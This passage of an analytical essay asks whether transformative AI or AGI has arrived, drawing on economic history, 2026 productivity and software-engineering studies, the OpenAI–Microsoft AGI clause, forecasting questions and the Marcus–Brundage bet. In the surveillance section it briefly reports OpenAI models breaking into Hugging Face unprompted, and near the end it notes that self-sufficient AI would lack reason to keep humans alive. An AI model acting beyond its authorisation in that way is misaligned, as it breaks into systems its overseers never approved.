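Karnofsky's phrase, tasks that "account for the majority of full-time jobs", could mean all the tasks in most jobs or most of the tasks in all jobs. Counting tasks makes more sense for wages, since an employer pays a nurse to write notes as well as to care for patients. It makes less sense for jobs, because a hospital can't replace a nurse with AI that does only 26% of the nurse's tasks. The hospital could hire fewer nurses, but someone would have to reorganise the work.

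Even on the more generous reading, AI would have to do more than 83% of cognitive work to meet the jobs clause. If we apply the Remote Labor Index's 15.8% to all cognitive work, AI accounts for about 9% of wages. FrontierCode's 49.1% gives 29%, and GPT-5.2's 70.9% on GDPval gives 43%. These estimates are crude because none of the benchmarks is a fair sample of cognitive work, but all three are below half of wages, so current AI doesn't seem to meet the clause.

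The strongest argument against this verdict rests on GDPval. The 70.9% score is a year old, and newer models may well score above 83%. Anyone who thinks GDPval represents office work fairly, and who counts tasks, could then conclude that AI has already met the clause. But by Brand and Burnham's reasoning, a high score would show that AI can do most tasks once somebody has defined them and gathered the files, which people would still have to do. Epoch's trial of six models on its own work also suggests that success on benchmarks doesn't carry over to an actual job. The verdict could change soon, since another sixfold improvement would raise the Remote Labor Index score to 95%, though success rates usually rise more slowly as they near 100%.

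### Surveillance, weapons and cyber operations

The surveillance clause covers technology centred on AI that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of a historic transition. None has visibly driven one yet. Drones have changed how armies fight in Ukraine, but much of that is due to cheap parts and remote pilots. AI systems have found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Both are serious, but neither has changed how most people live.

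The definition also requires a larger change than it may seem to. On Muehlhauser's six measures, neither world war had nearly as large an effect as the industrial revolution, so an AI weapon could decide a major war and still not be transformative. It would need to have a more lasting effect, such as giving one group permanent control.

Surveillance is the hardest case to judge. Karnofsky suggested that AI might greatly increase what governments can monitor by reducing the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data. If 50 million people each send 40 messages a day, and a censor can read 5,000 a day, the government would need 400,000 censors to read everything. A language model can read the messages instead, and it doesn't have to be very reliable if officials check the ones it flags.

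Today's AI might therefore already be advanced enough, and the clause could be read as requiring no more than that. Economic figures might not show this, because the first transformation could be political. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) notes that AI will probably be transformative in many ways and asks which will come first. But reading messages cheaply is only one part of permanent control. A government would also need police who follow orders and a way to keep people from switching to encrypted messages or meeting in person. Several governments had extensive surveillance before language models existed, so showing that this clause has been met would require evidence that AI was the main cause of a lasting change in how they rule.

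## Has AI changed the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution?

Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI requires an actual transition, so testing AI systems can't settle whether they meet it. We have to compare AI's effect on the economy with that of the industrial revolution, which historians usually date to about 1760–1830 in Britain. Those years brought cotton mills, better steam engines and the first railways, but incomes grew very slowly for most of the period.

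### British growth before, during and after 1760–1830

In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) fitted trend lines to annual estimates of output per person from 1270 to 1913. The table combines their results with older estimates by Crafts, quoted in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, for two shorter periods.

| Years | Growth in output per person, per year | Source |
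|---|---|---|
| 1270–1770 | 0.2% | Crafts and Mills |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | Crafts and Mills |
| 1700–1760 | 0.31% | *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* |
| 1780–1801 | 0.35% | *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | Crafts and Mills |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | Crafts and Mills |

During the decades of the industrial revolution's famous inventions, output per person grew barely faster than it had in the early eighteenth century. It had grown about three times as fast between 1663 and 1707, long before the first cotton mill. Growth of 0.27% a year compounds to 18% over 60 years, compared with 85% for growth of 1.03% a year.

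Crafts and Mills chose 1822 as the turning point by eye, starting from a historical account of the period. They mention another analysis that found turning points in 1582 and 1853. The exact date is therefore uncertain, but 1822 and 1853 are both at least 50 years after 1769, when Richard Arkwright patented a spinning machine and James Watt patented an improved steam engine.

Workers' incomes rose slowly too. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) estimates that in the 50 years to 1820, output per worker rose by 15.9% and workers' earnings, adjusted for inflation, rose by 11.6%. Steam power made little difference to the economy's overall efficiency until after 1830.

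But the economy had already changed in a way these averages don't show. According to Crafts, the old economy could support population growth of a little under 0.5% a year before wages started to fall. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13% a year. In earlier times that growth would have cut wages by about 25%, but instead they rose by 11.6%.

### Growth, productivity and jobs in late 2026

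The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Output rose by about 1.1% in three months, which would compound to 4.3% over a year at the same pace. This is fast for a rich country, but growth in a single quarter is weak evidence of the trend.

Output per hour of work is a better guide to whether AI is making people more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calculated that growth has also averaged 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, a figure quoted by Feng (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a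 Chinese news report on AI and productivity. Productivity was therefore growing no faster in late 2026 than its average over a period that began almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

Furman told Feng that AI may have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, which is less than a tenth of a point a year. Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD business school, told Feng that he could find no AI miracle in the figures. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that the effect on productivity has been small, and that the recent improvement probably has causes older than generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

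To match the industrial revolution, AI would have to change the pace of economic growth, and so far it has hardly done so. American productivity is growing about five times as fast as output per worker did in Britain between 1770 and 1830, but growth in modern economies exceeded the British rate long before language models existed.

Growth elsewhere doesn't change this conclusion. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. With American growth at 4.3%, the rest of the world would have to grow by about 25% a year for gross world product to grow by 20%, the bottom of Cotra's range. No other large economy is growing nearly that fast.

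American unemployment was 4.0% in November, although payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). AI could still be replacing some workers despite the low rate, because spending on AI also creates jobs, which could hide losses elsewhere.

### Spending on AI and gains from AI

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody uses it, so a boom in AI spending shows only what companies expect from AI. Any gains from using AI would appear later, as more or better output from the same amount of work.

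Spending on AI is on a historic scale. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications.

AI data centres have so far added much less to American GDP than was spent on them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without them. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which counts towards other countries' GDP, so the net contribution to American GDP was about 0.3%.

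AI has also raised share prices, and shareholders tend to spend more when their shares go up. Furman estimates that, in total since the boom began in mid-2024, the buildout and the stock market boom have lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points and raised GDP by about 0.6%, which is as much as an economy growing at 20% a year would add in about 12 days.

Furman warns that this is only one model, and the estimate leaves out any gains from using AI. He sees some signs of these gains but calls them "debatable and not large". If the boom ended and the gains in share prices disappeared, he expects growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year. That is a good reason not to treat today's growth as the start of a permanent acceleration. Productivity gains usually outlast the spending that produced them, because people keep using better methods even when share prices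 fall.

### Twice as much code and slightly more software

If AI were already transforming any part of the economy, we would expect to see it in software, where the tools are most advanced and people adopted them early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code.

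The developers reached the target after ten months. Average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they adopted it, and allowed for changes that affected all developers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

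The typical change became larger, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. More of the changes added features or fixed faults, and developers did not have to undo more of them than before. But each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle, and the share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. He and colleagues do not know what the extra code was worth, and they consider the company an unusually favourable case because it gave staff unlimited use of AI tools.

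*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined what happened to the extra code. It compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows how much each kind of output grew among developers who adopted all three generations of AI tools, from simple autocomplete to agents that work alone.

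| Output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either the additional apps are not very good or people need more time to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, so some of the gains may be there.

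### How a bottleneck limits the gains

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a "weak link" model, in which a product needs several steps and the slow ones hold back the rest. Somebody has to decide what to build, check the code, combine the pieces and launch the result. If AI speeds up only writing code, unfinished work piles up at the next step.

The size of the loss depends on how easily a firm can replace one step with more of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the scarcer input alone determines output, so a factory with 100 left shoes and 60 right shoes can sell only 60 pairs. The higher the elasticity, the more easily extra units of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows.

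Suppose, to keep the example simple, that software needs only code, *c*, and later human work, *h*, and that the two start at 1 and are equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3).

| Code | Later human work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 17.3 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Twice as much code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, so the exact figures matter less than the existence of a ceiling. However good AI becomes at writing code, output can't rise much further until the later steps speed up too. The last row shows how much output rises when they do.

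The cotton industry had a similar problem. The spinning machines of the 1770s and 1780s produced more yarn than weavers could easily use, so for some years hand weavers were in great demand. Power looms became common only in the 1820s and 1830s.

AI may remove its bottleneck sooner. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84% during the study period. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can remove such obstacles where the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Deciding what customers want depends on much institutional knowledge, so that step may remain a bottleneck longer than code review.

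### What has happened to software engineers' jobs

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on employment in an occupation that AI affects directly. Chen and Stratton, both economists at Harvard, studied 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, the economists could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or never.

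Coding agents raised the amount of code by 30%, but Chen and Stratton found no clear rise in the number of tasks firms completed. Their data rule out an increase of more than 12%. As in the other two studies, review seems to have been the obstacle. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code.

They found no significant change in employment either. The results rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff. The estimate for engineers is less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so agents could have eliminated one engineering job in ten without the study clearly detecting it. The study would also miss job losses at firms that never adopted AI but lost customers to firms that did.

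Carollo and colleagues write that the wider evidence shows small and mixed effects on jobs, with some signs of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the change to come later. Mihov gave Feng the example of radiologists. Hospitals want more of them because a radiologist with AI can read many more scans, although many people expected AI to eliminate the job.

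The figures so far don't show a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, but most statistics for 1800 didn't show one either. People who believe the transformation has begun can accept all these figures and argue that they measure it too early or in the wrong way.

### Transformation as a process with no single date

One version of this argument is that transformative AI will arrive gradually rather than on a particular day. Models improve a little at a time, firms work out uses for them, and each use makes the next model easier to adopt. The start and finish become clear only in hindsight. On this view, the process is already under way, and a rise in productivity growth from, say, 2% to 4% a year would make the change dramatic within a decade.

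It is true that historians can't name the day the industrial revolution began, and they disagree even about the decade in which growth took off, as the two turning points of 1822 and 1853 show. But some periods still clearly fall outside it. Britain was industrialising in 1850 and was not in 1650. The lack of a start date doesn't show which of those years 2026 resembles more.

An economy that grows by 2% a year is 22% larger after ten years, and one that grows by 4% is 48% larger. That difference would transform public finances and many people's lives, but far less than industrialisation did. The faster growth would have to last for generations to have an effect on that scale. After a century, the first economy would be about 7 times its original size and the second about 50 times.

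Faster growth often doesn't last. By 1700, output per person had grown by 0.84% a year for several decades, which was better evidence of a revolution than anyone had in 1810, but growth soon slowed to 0.27%. The computer boom of the late 1990s also raised American productivity growth, but only for some years.

Whether a change is comparable also depends on how it is measured. Furman told Feng that he favours a forecast that American productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. That one-point increase would be larger than Britain's after 1822, which was about three quarters of a point. But Britain's growth rate almost quadrupled, while the American rate would rise by two thirds and would have to reach 6% to quadruple. The ratio seems the better comparison, because an extra point of growth was a far greater departure from the norm when incomes had been nearly flat for centuries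 than it would be now.

### The delay in gains from electricity

A better argument is based on the history of electricity. Its gains in American factories came two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. A factory in the 1880s had one big steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first swapped the engine for a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The great improvement came later, when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter buildings and switch off machines they weren't using.

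Companies may now be at the equivalent of the first stage. Giving a programmer an AI tool without changing the review process is like attaching a new motor to the old shafts. Furman described to Feng a "J-curve", in which a new technology lowers productivity before raising it. Some firms have hired people to work out how to use AI, and so far the only result is more hours of work. Most haven't adopted it seriously. Perhaps one in ten has learned to use it well and is seeing large gains. Furman thinks the other firms would gradually catch up even if the models stopped improving.

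This is a good reply to anyone who takes today's productivity figures as proof that AI will never matter. But it gives little positive reason to expect a revolution, because unimportant inventions also leave no trace in the statistics at first. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is an industrial revolution in its early stages. If nine in ten such revolutions start slowly and all lesser inventions do, then after seeing a slow start the person should revise the chance to

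(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 28%.

The slow start hardly matters in either direction, and any confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as what the systems can do.

Growth in the leading economies stayed roughly steady while electricity spread. Electricity may well have kept growth from slowing, but it did not speed it up as the industrial revolution had. If AI follows exactly the same path, it will be transformative by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition but not by Karnofsky's.

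### Output that GDP misses

AI may already be transforming the economy through free services that GDP misses. Advice from a chatbot may even lower GDP if it saves someone a lawyer's fee. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites research that found large consumer gains from online shopping and fast internet access. Smith also recalls that information technology was already raising productivity in 1998, when the economist Paul Krugman predicted that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had.

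GDP surely misses some of AI's benefits, but the missing amount would have to be enormous for true growth to be 20% instead of 4.3%. Furman puts the data centre buildout at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, which implies an American economy of about $34 trillion. The benefits that GDP misses would therefore have to be worth about $5.3 trillion more than they were a year ago, or over $15,000 more per person. Sustaining 20% growth would require an even larger increase the next year. Few people would give up $15,000 a year to keep free advice, valuable as it is, let alone $15,000 more each year.

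The figures for the industrial revolution have the same fault. They don't fully capture how much better trains were than stagecoaches, or the benefits of cheap, washable cotton clothes. If we add the hidden benefits of AI, we should add those of steam and cotton too, and the comparison may not change much. Some of the largest effects of industrialisation were also visible without GDP, such as a 36-year rise in life expectancy, although that took well over a century.

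### What an observer could have known in 1810

Muehlhauser suggested in a 2019 footnote to his account of transformative AI that the industrial revolution's eventual effect may have been "essentially guaranteed by 1810", although most of it came later. He did not say that AI had already guaranteed a similar transformation, but his remark is probably the best basis for making that claim now. If Britain's transformation was guaranteed while output per person was growing at 0.27% a year, ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't rule out that one from AI is already guaranteed.

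To use this argument, though, we need to know how an observer in 1810 could have distinguished a revolution from just another useful invention. Growth figures would not have helped, because nobody had them and they would have looked unremarkable anyway. Even twentieth-century historians with plenty of records believed that output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, more than three times the rate that Crafts now accepts for the period as a whole.

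The best economic evidence would have been that wages were holding up while the population grew more than twice as fast as the old economy could support. An observer would have needed to know how fast the population was growing, but Britain held its first census only in 1801. The observer would also have needed a theory of what normally happens when a population grows. Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that people would multiply until poverty stopped them. His theory described the past fairly well, and someone who believed it in 1810 would have expected wages to fall eventually.

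The technology itself offered better clues. In 1589 William Lee had invented a machine for knitting stockings. It was ingenious and put some hand knitters out of work, but it was of little use for anything except knitting. By 1810 steam engines pumped water out of mines, drove cotton mills and moved boats, and engineers were still making them more efficient. Steam engines also helped to produce more steam engines, because they drained the mines that supplied coal for making the iron in new engines. A well-informed observer could reasonably have thought steam far more likely than Lee's machine to change the world.

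AI easily passes this test and looks much more like the steam engine than the stocking frame. Carollo and colleagues think it already shows the signs of a general-purpose technology, including steady improvement. AI also helps people develop better AI.

But so did electricity and the computer. Both spread to almost every industry and kept improving, and engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. The clues of 1810 distinguish general-purpose technologies from ordinary inventions, but they don't distinguish the steam engine, which was part of a transition like the one Karnofsky had in mind, from later technologies that weren't. Future AI might differ from these later technologies by taking over the work of inventing, including the steps that people still had to do when they used computers. For now, people still choose most of the problems and run most of the experiments.

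"Guaranteed" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the machines of 1810 were enough to transform Britain, or that people were bound to invent better ones. The first seems false, because the gains from steam came after 1830 and depended on much better engines and on railways, which hardly existed in 1810. The second may be true, but then it is hard to see why the guarantee dates from 1810 rather than 1769, or 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine, which pumped water out of a mine.

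Stiennon argued that the models of January 2026 could greatly transform the economy even if nobody improved them, and Furman agrees that firms are using only a small part of what current models can do. Yet Furman forecasts productivity growth of about 2.5% a year, and his forecast presumably allows for better models. If he is right, the gains guaranteed by existing AI are useful but well short of an industrial revolution. It may be reasonable to expect more because later models will be far better, but that is a forecast about those models and doesn't show that AI has already secured the outcome.

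The argument that the AI revolution is still in its early stages can't be proved wrong as people usually state it. If growth stays at 2%, supporters can say it is too early to see the effect, and if growth rises, they can say the revolution is confirmed. Someone could have made the same argument about nuclear power in 1960 and could still make it today. The argument becomes testable only when supporters say roughly how large the effect will be and how long it will take. The history of electricity suggests several decades at most. British industrialisation took longer, but news, technology and money travel much faster now than in 1810, so supporters who ask for another 50 years should explain why AI would take as long as steam power did.

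### Whether people and organisations will set the pace

The slow pace of human and organisational change may also explain why such capable systems have had such small effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think this pace will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They contrast their view with the belief that a superintelligence would easily overcome these obstacles, and with the wish to protect existing professions and institutions from change.

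Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to show that a drug is safe. They think many people go no further than assuming that AI will cure everything soon or concluding that it can't. They would rather ask how to make testing faster, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations. Faster testing could bring the benefits sooner, but someone would have to change the rules and persuade patients and doctors to trust them.

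The studies of software fit this account well. AI made code much easier to write, but the gains shrank wherever people had to check or approve it. The account is also more specific than the claim that a revolution has begun, because it predicts where the delays should be. If firms with excellent review processes gained as little as everyone else, that would count against it.

The evidence on how quickly organisations can change is less clear. In a study by He and colleagues, a company handed much of its code review to machines within months, whereas factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. AI adoption raised output by 44% on code collections the company had started since 2022, but by only 12%, a statistically uncertain gain, on older ones. The researchers can't separate the effect of the code's age from that of the more modern technology behind the newer code. If new organisations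 also find AI easier to use than old ones do, change may come mainly from new firms replacing established ones, without waiting for those firms to reform, although hospitals and governments are much harder to replace than software companies.

The pace of change also still depends partly on what AI can do. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents produced when given open-ended research to do. Reorganising the work would not have made those papers good. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If future models close that gap, they will also be able to do some of the deciding and checking that now delays other work, and organisations might then matter less than Kapoor and colleagues expect.

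*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "transformative" differently from Karnofsky. It counts even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". Someone could therefore accept the essay's whole position and still deny that transformative AI, in Karnofsky's sense, has arrived or ever will.

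If people do set the pace, growth figures may never show clearly whether AI has transformed the economy. At a steady 2% a year, American output per person would grow about sevenfold in a century, making life in 2126 as different from ours as ours is from life in 1926. AI might be responsible for most of that increase, because growth would otherwise have slowed as good ideas became harder to find. Historians would have to work out AI's share by estimating what would have happened without it, as they still do with steam.

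## What would settle whether a threshold has been crossed?

Supporters of a gradual AI revolution could make their claim testable by saying in advance what they expect to see and by when. People have tried to do this for AGI, some with money at stake. The largest sums depended on a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it got rights to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, but not to AGI itself. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this clause through seven years of announcements. The contract later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically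 valuable work, which is almost the same wording as OpenAI's charter. The contract therefore left the same questions open as the charter, such as whether physical work counts and which year's work to use.

The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion in total.

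This test concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so somebody would have had to forecast them rather than read them from a company's accounts. Whether a system passed would also depend on competitors. OpenAI could charge a great deal for a system that could do most office work if no other company had one, but if three companies released equally good systems in the same month, prices would fall and perhaps none of them could make $100 billion.

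In October 2025, the companies changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). In a joint statement in February 2026, they confirmed that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later, new terms replaced the arrangement with fixed dates (OpenAI, 2026).

| Terms | What AGI would have required | What AGI would have changed |
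|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's rights would not have covered AGI |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI and verification by an expert panel | OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights would have ended; Microsoft's licence for models and products would have run through 2032 anyway |
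| April 2026 | No test | Nothing: payments continue through 2030 up to a cap, and a non-exclusive licence runs through 2032 |

The panel addressed a real conflict of interest. OpenAI would have saved money by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would have gained from a late declaration. But the announcement didn't specify the panel's members, who would choose them, what criteria they would use, or what evidence they could demand. Honest experts could have accepted every test result for a system like the invented Heron and still disagreed about whether it was AGI, because they would first have had to choose a definition. They would have made that choice knowing how much each definition was worth to the two companies.

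The April 2026 announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies because payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Brockman's later remark that the term no longer had a contractual role supports this. Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era four months after the new terms. A formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have gone to the panel under the October 2025 terms, but payments now depend only on the date and the total already paid.

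### Two forecasting questions

The forecasting website Metaculus has much more detailed criteria. It has two long-running questions about AGI, one on "weakly general" AI and a harder one on "general" AI. The weaker question opened in January 2020. It requires a single system to meet four conditions, all of which its writers thought a typical college-educated person could easily meet:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots.
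- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. In a typical item, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the system has to say what "it" is.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
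- Learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick counted all of the four criteria except the Atari game as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT.

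*Montezuma's Revenge* became famous among AI researchers because it gives a beginner almost no feedback. The player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring any points, and most mistakes are fatal. A system that learns by repeating whatever earned points therefore has nothing to learn from. In 2015 a DeepMind system learned to play dozens of Atari games, many of them as well as people, but scored zero on this one after about 900 hours of play. Specialised programs later explored the game thoroughly, but they needed far more than 100 hours of play and could not do other tasks such as sitting an exam.

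Language models can take the exam, but developers have little reason to spend money on an official attempt at a 1984 game under a 100-hour limit. The missing result may reflect what people bother to test more than what AI can do. It's also unclear whether a model trained on walkthroughs of the game would count as having learned it "from the screen".

Mollick's count is generous under the question's rules. It uses three models, while the rules require a single system. The limit of ten SAT exams was meant to stop developers from training a system for the test, but a model's training data, drawn from much of the internet, probably includes more than ten. Metaculus staff also pointed out that judges at past Loebner contests asked chatbots Winograd questions, which suggests a tougher test than the small talk in Jones and Bergen's experiment. A strict reader could therefore say that no single system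 has officially met several of the conditions, even though current models are clearly good enough at the mathematics.

The "general AI" question is harder in other ways. The copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can use text, images and audio to try to identify it as an AI. The system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. Finally, it must average at least 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects and score at least 90% on programming problems from the APPS benchmark.

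Small differences in wording matter here too. A system can average 90% by scoring 95% in 54 subjects and zero in the other three. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a mirror of the question on another forecasting site, prevents this by requiring at least 75% in every subject, but the copy from February 2026 has no such minimum. The conditions also differ in how much reliability they require, and a single demonstration is enough for the model car.

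Both questions were still open in late October 2026, and the table gives the Metaculus medians from that time. The earlier figure for weakly general AI is from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the other is from Longterm Wiki.

| Question | Earlier median | Median in October 2026 | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | February 2027 (in June 2025) | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
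| General AI | April 2033 (in February 2026) | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The median forecast date for weakly general AI moved seven months later during 16 months of rapid progress. A likely explanation is that forecasters were considering not only AI's ability but also how long it would take for someone to run an awkward test. The median date for general AI moved almost two and a half years earlier over eight months.

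On a third question, the median forecast is that the first superintelligence will appear 28 months after weak AGI. Counting from the September 2027 median for weak AGI, that would be January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians from separate questions don't strictly add up, and different people answered these. Still, the order isn't absurd, because a superintelligence might arrive before anyone had filmed a robot building the Ferrari.

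Metaculus has cleanly settled one AGI question, on whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI. The answer was no. The question was easy to settle because it concerned only what OpenAI said.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose tasks closer to what people value. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of these ten things by the end of that year:

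1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the twists, know when to laugh, and explain the characters' motives.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer similar questions about it.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
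6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or from conversations with a non-expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

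If AI succeeds at eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. Brundage breaks even on average only if the chance of success is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. In January 2025, only 54 forecasters took part in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, though that forecast is nearly two years old.

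On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched Astra, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, as far as he knew. He had predicted that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

The autumn's mathematical results make a score of zero hard to defend. Astra formalised the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and almost half of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with checkable code. Task 10 concerns arbitrary proofs from the literature rather than new proofs by AI, but the skill is much the same. Some judges would surely accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for the "paradigm-shifting" task, if they count mathematics as science and if people were little enough involved. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is good evidence for task 4, although those were short puzzle games and the task covers "almost any" video game. GitHub's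 rewrite, at 800,000 lines, was 80 times the length task 6 requires, but an expert engineer directed it and nobody could promise that it had no bugs.

The rest depends heavily on the panel of judges that Marcus and Brundage agreed to use. Someone can check a legal brief for invented cases in an afternoon. Whether a novel is good enough for a Pulitzer is harder to judge, since even human experts can disagree. In 2012, the Pulitzer fiction jury nominated three books, and the board gave the prize to none of them.

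Eight successes would be strong evidence of breadth, because the tasks range from comedy to case law and a developer would struggle to train specially for all of them. They would not show that any one system was an AGI, because the bet refers to "AI systems" and eight specialised systems could win it together. The tasks also don't require a system to work for months and improve at the job, which is where current agents seem weakest.

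### Replacing AGI with narrower milestones

Some forecasters have concluded that the broad terms can't be fixed and have proposed narrower ones. Ajeya Cotra, whose growth threshold for transformative AI appeared earlier, now also uses the idea of a self-sufficient AI population. AI systems would be self-sufficient if they could keep themselves running and continue to grow in number after every human disappeared, which would mean repairing power stations, mining metals and making new chips.

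This standard is far higher than any definition of AGI that covers only cognitive work, and today's AI is nowhere near meeting it. It matters for safety because AI that depends on people to run its power stations has a strong reason to keep them alive, which self-sufficient AI would lack.

Cotra's six milestones mark the way there. They apply three standards to AI research, meaning the work of designing better AI, and the same three to AI production, meaning the physical industry that makes chips, data centres and the power they use:

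- *Adequacy*: AI can keep the work going without people, even if progress is much slower.
- *Parity*: AI without people does as well as people without AI.
- *Supremacy*: AI does so well alone that adding people makes little difference.

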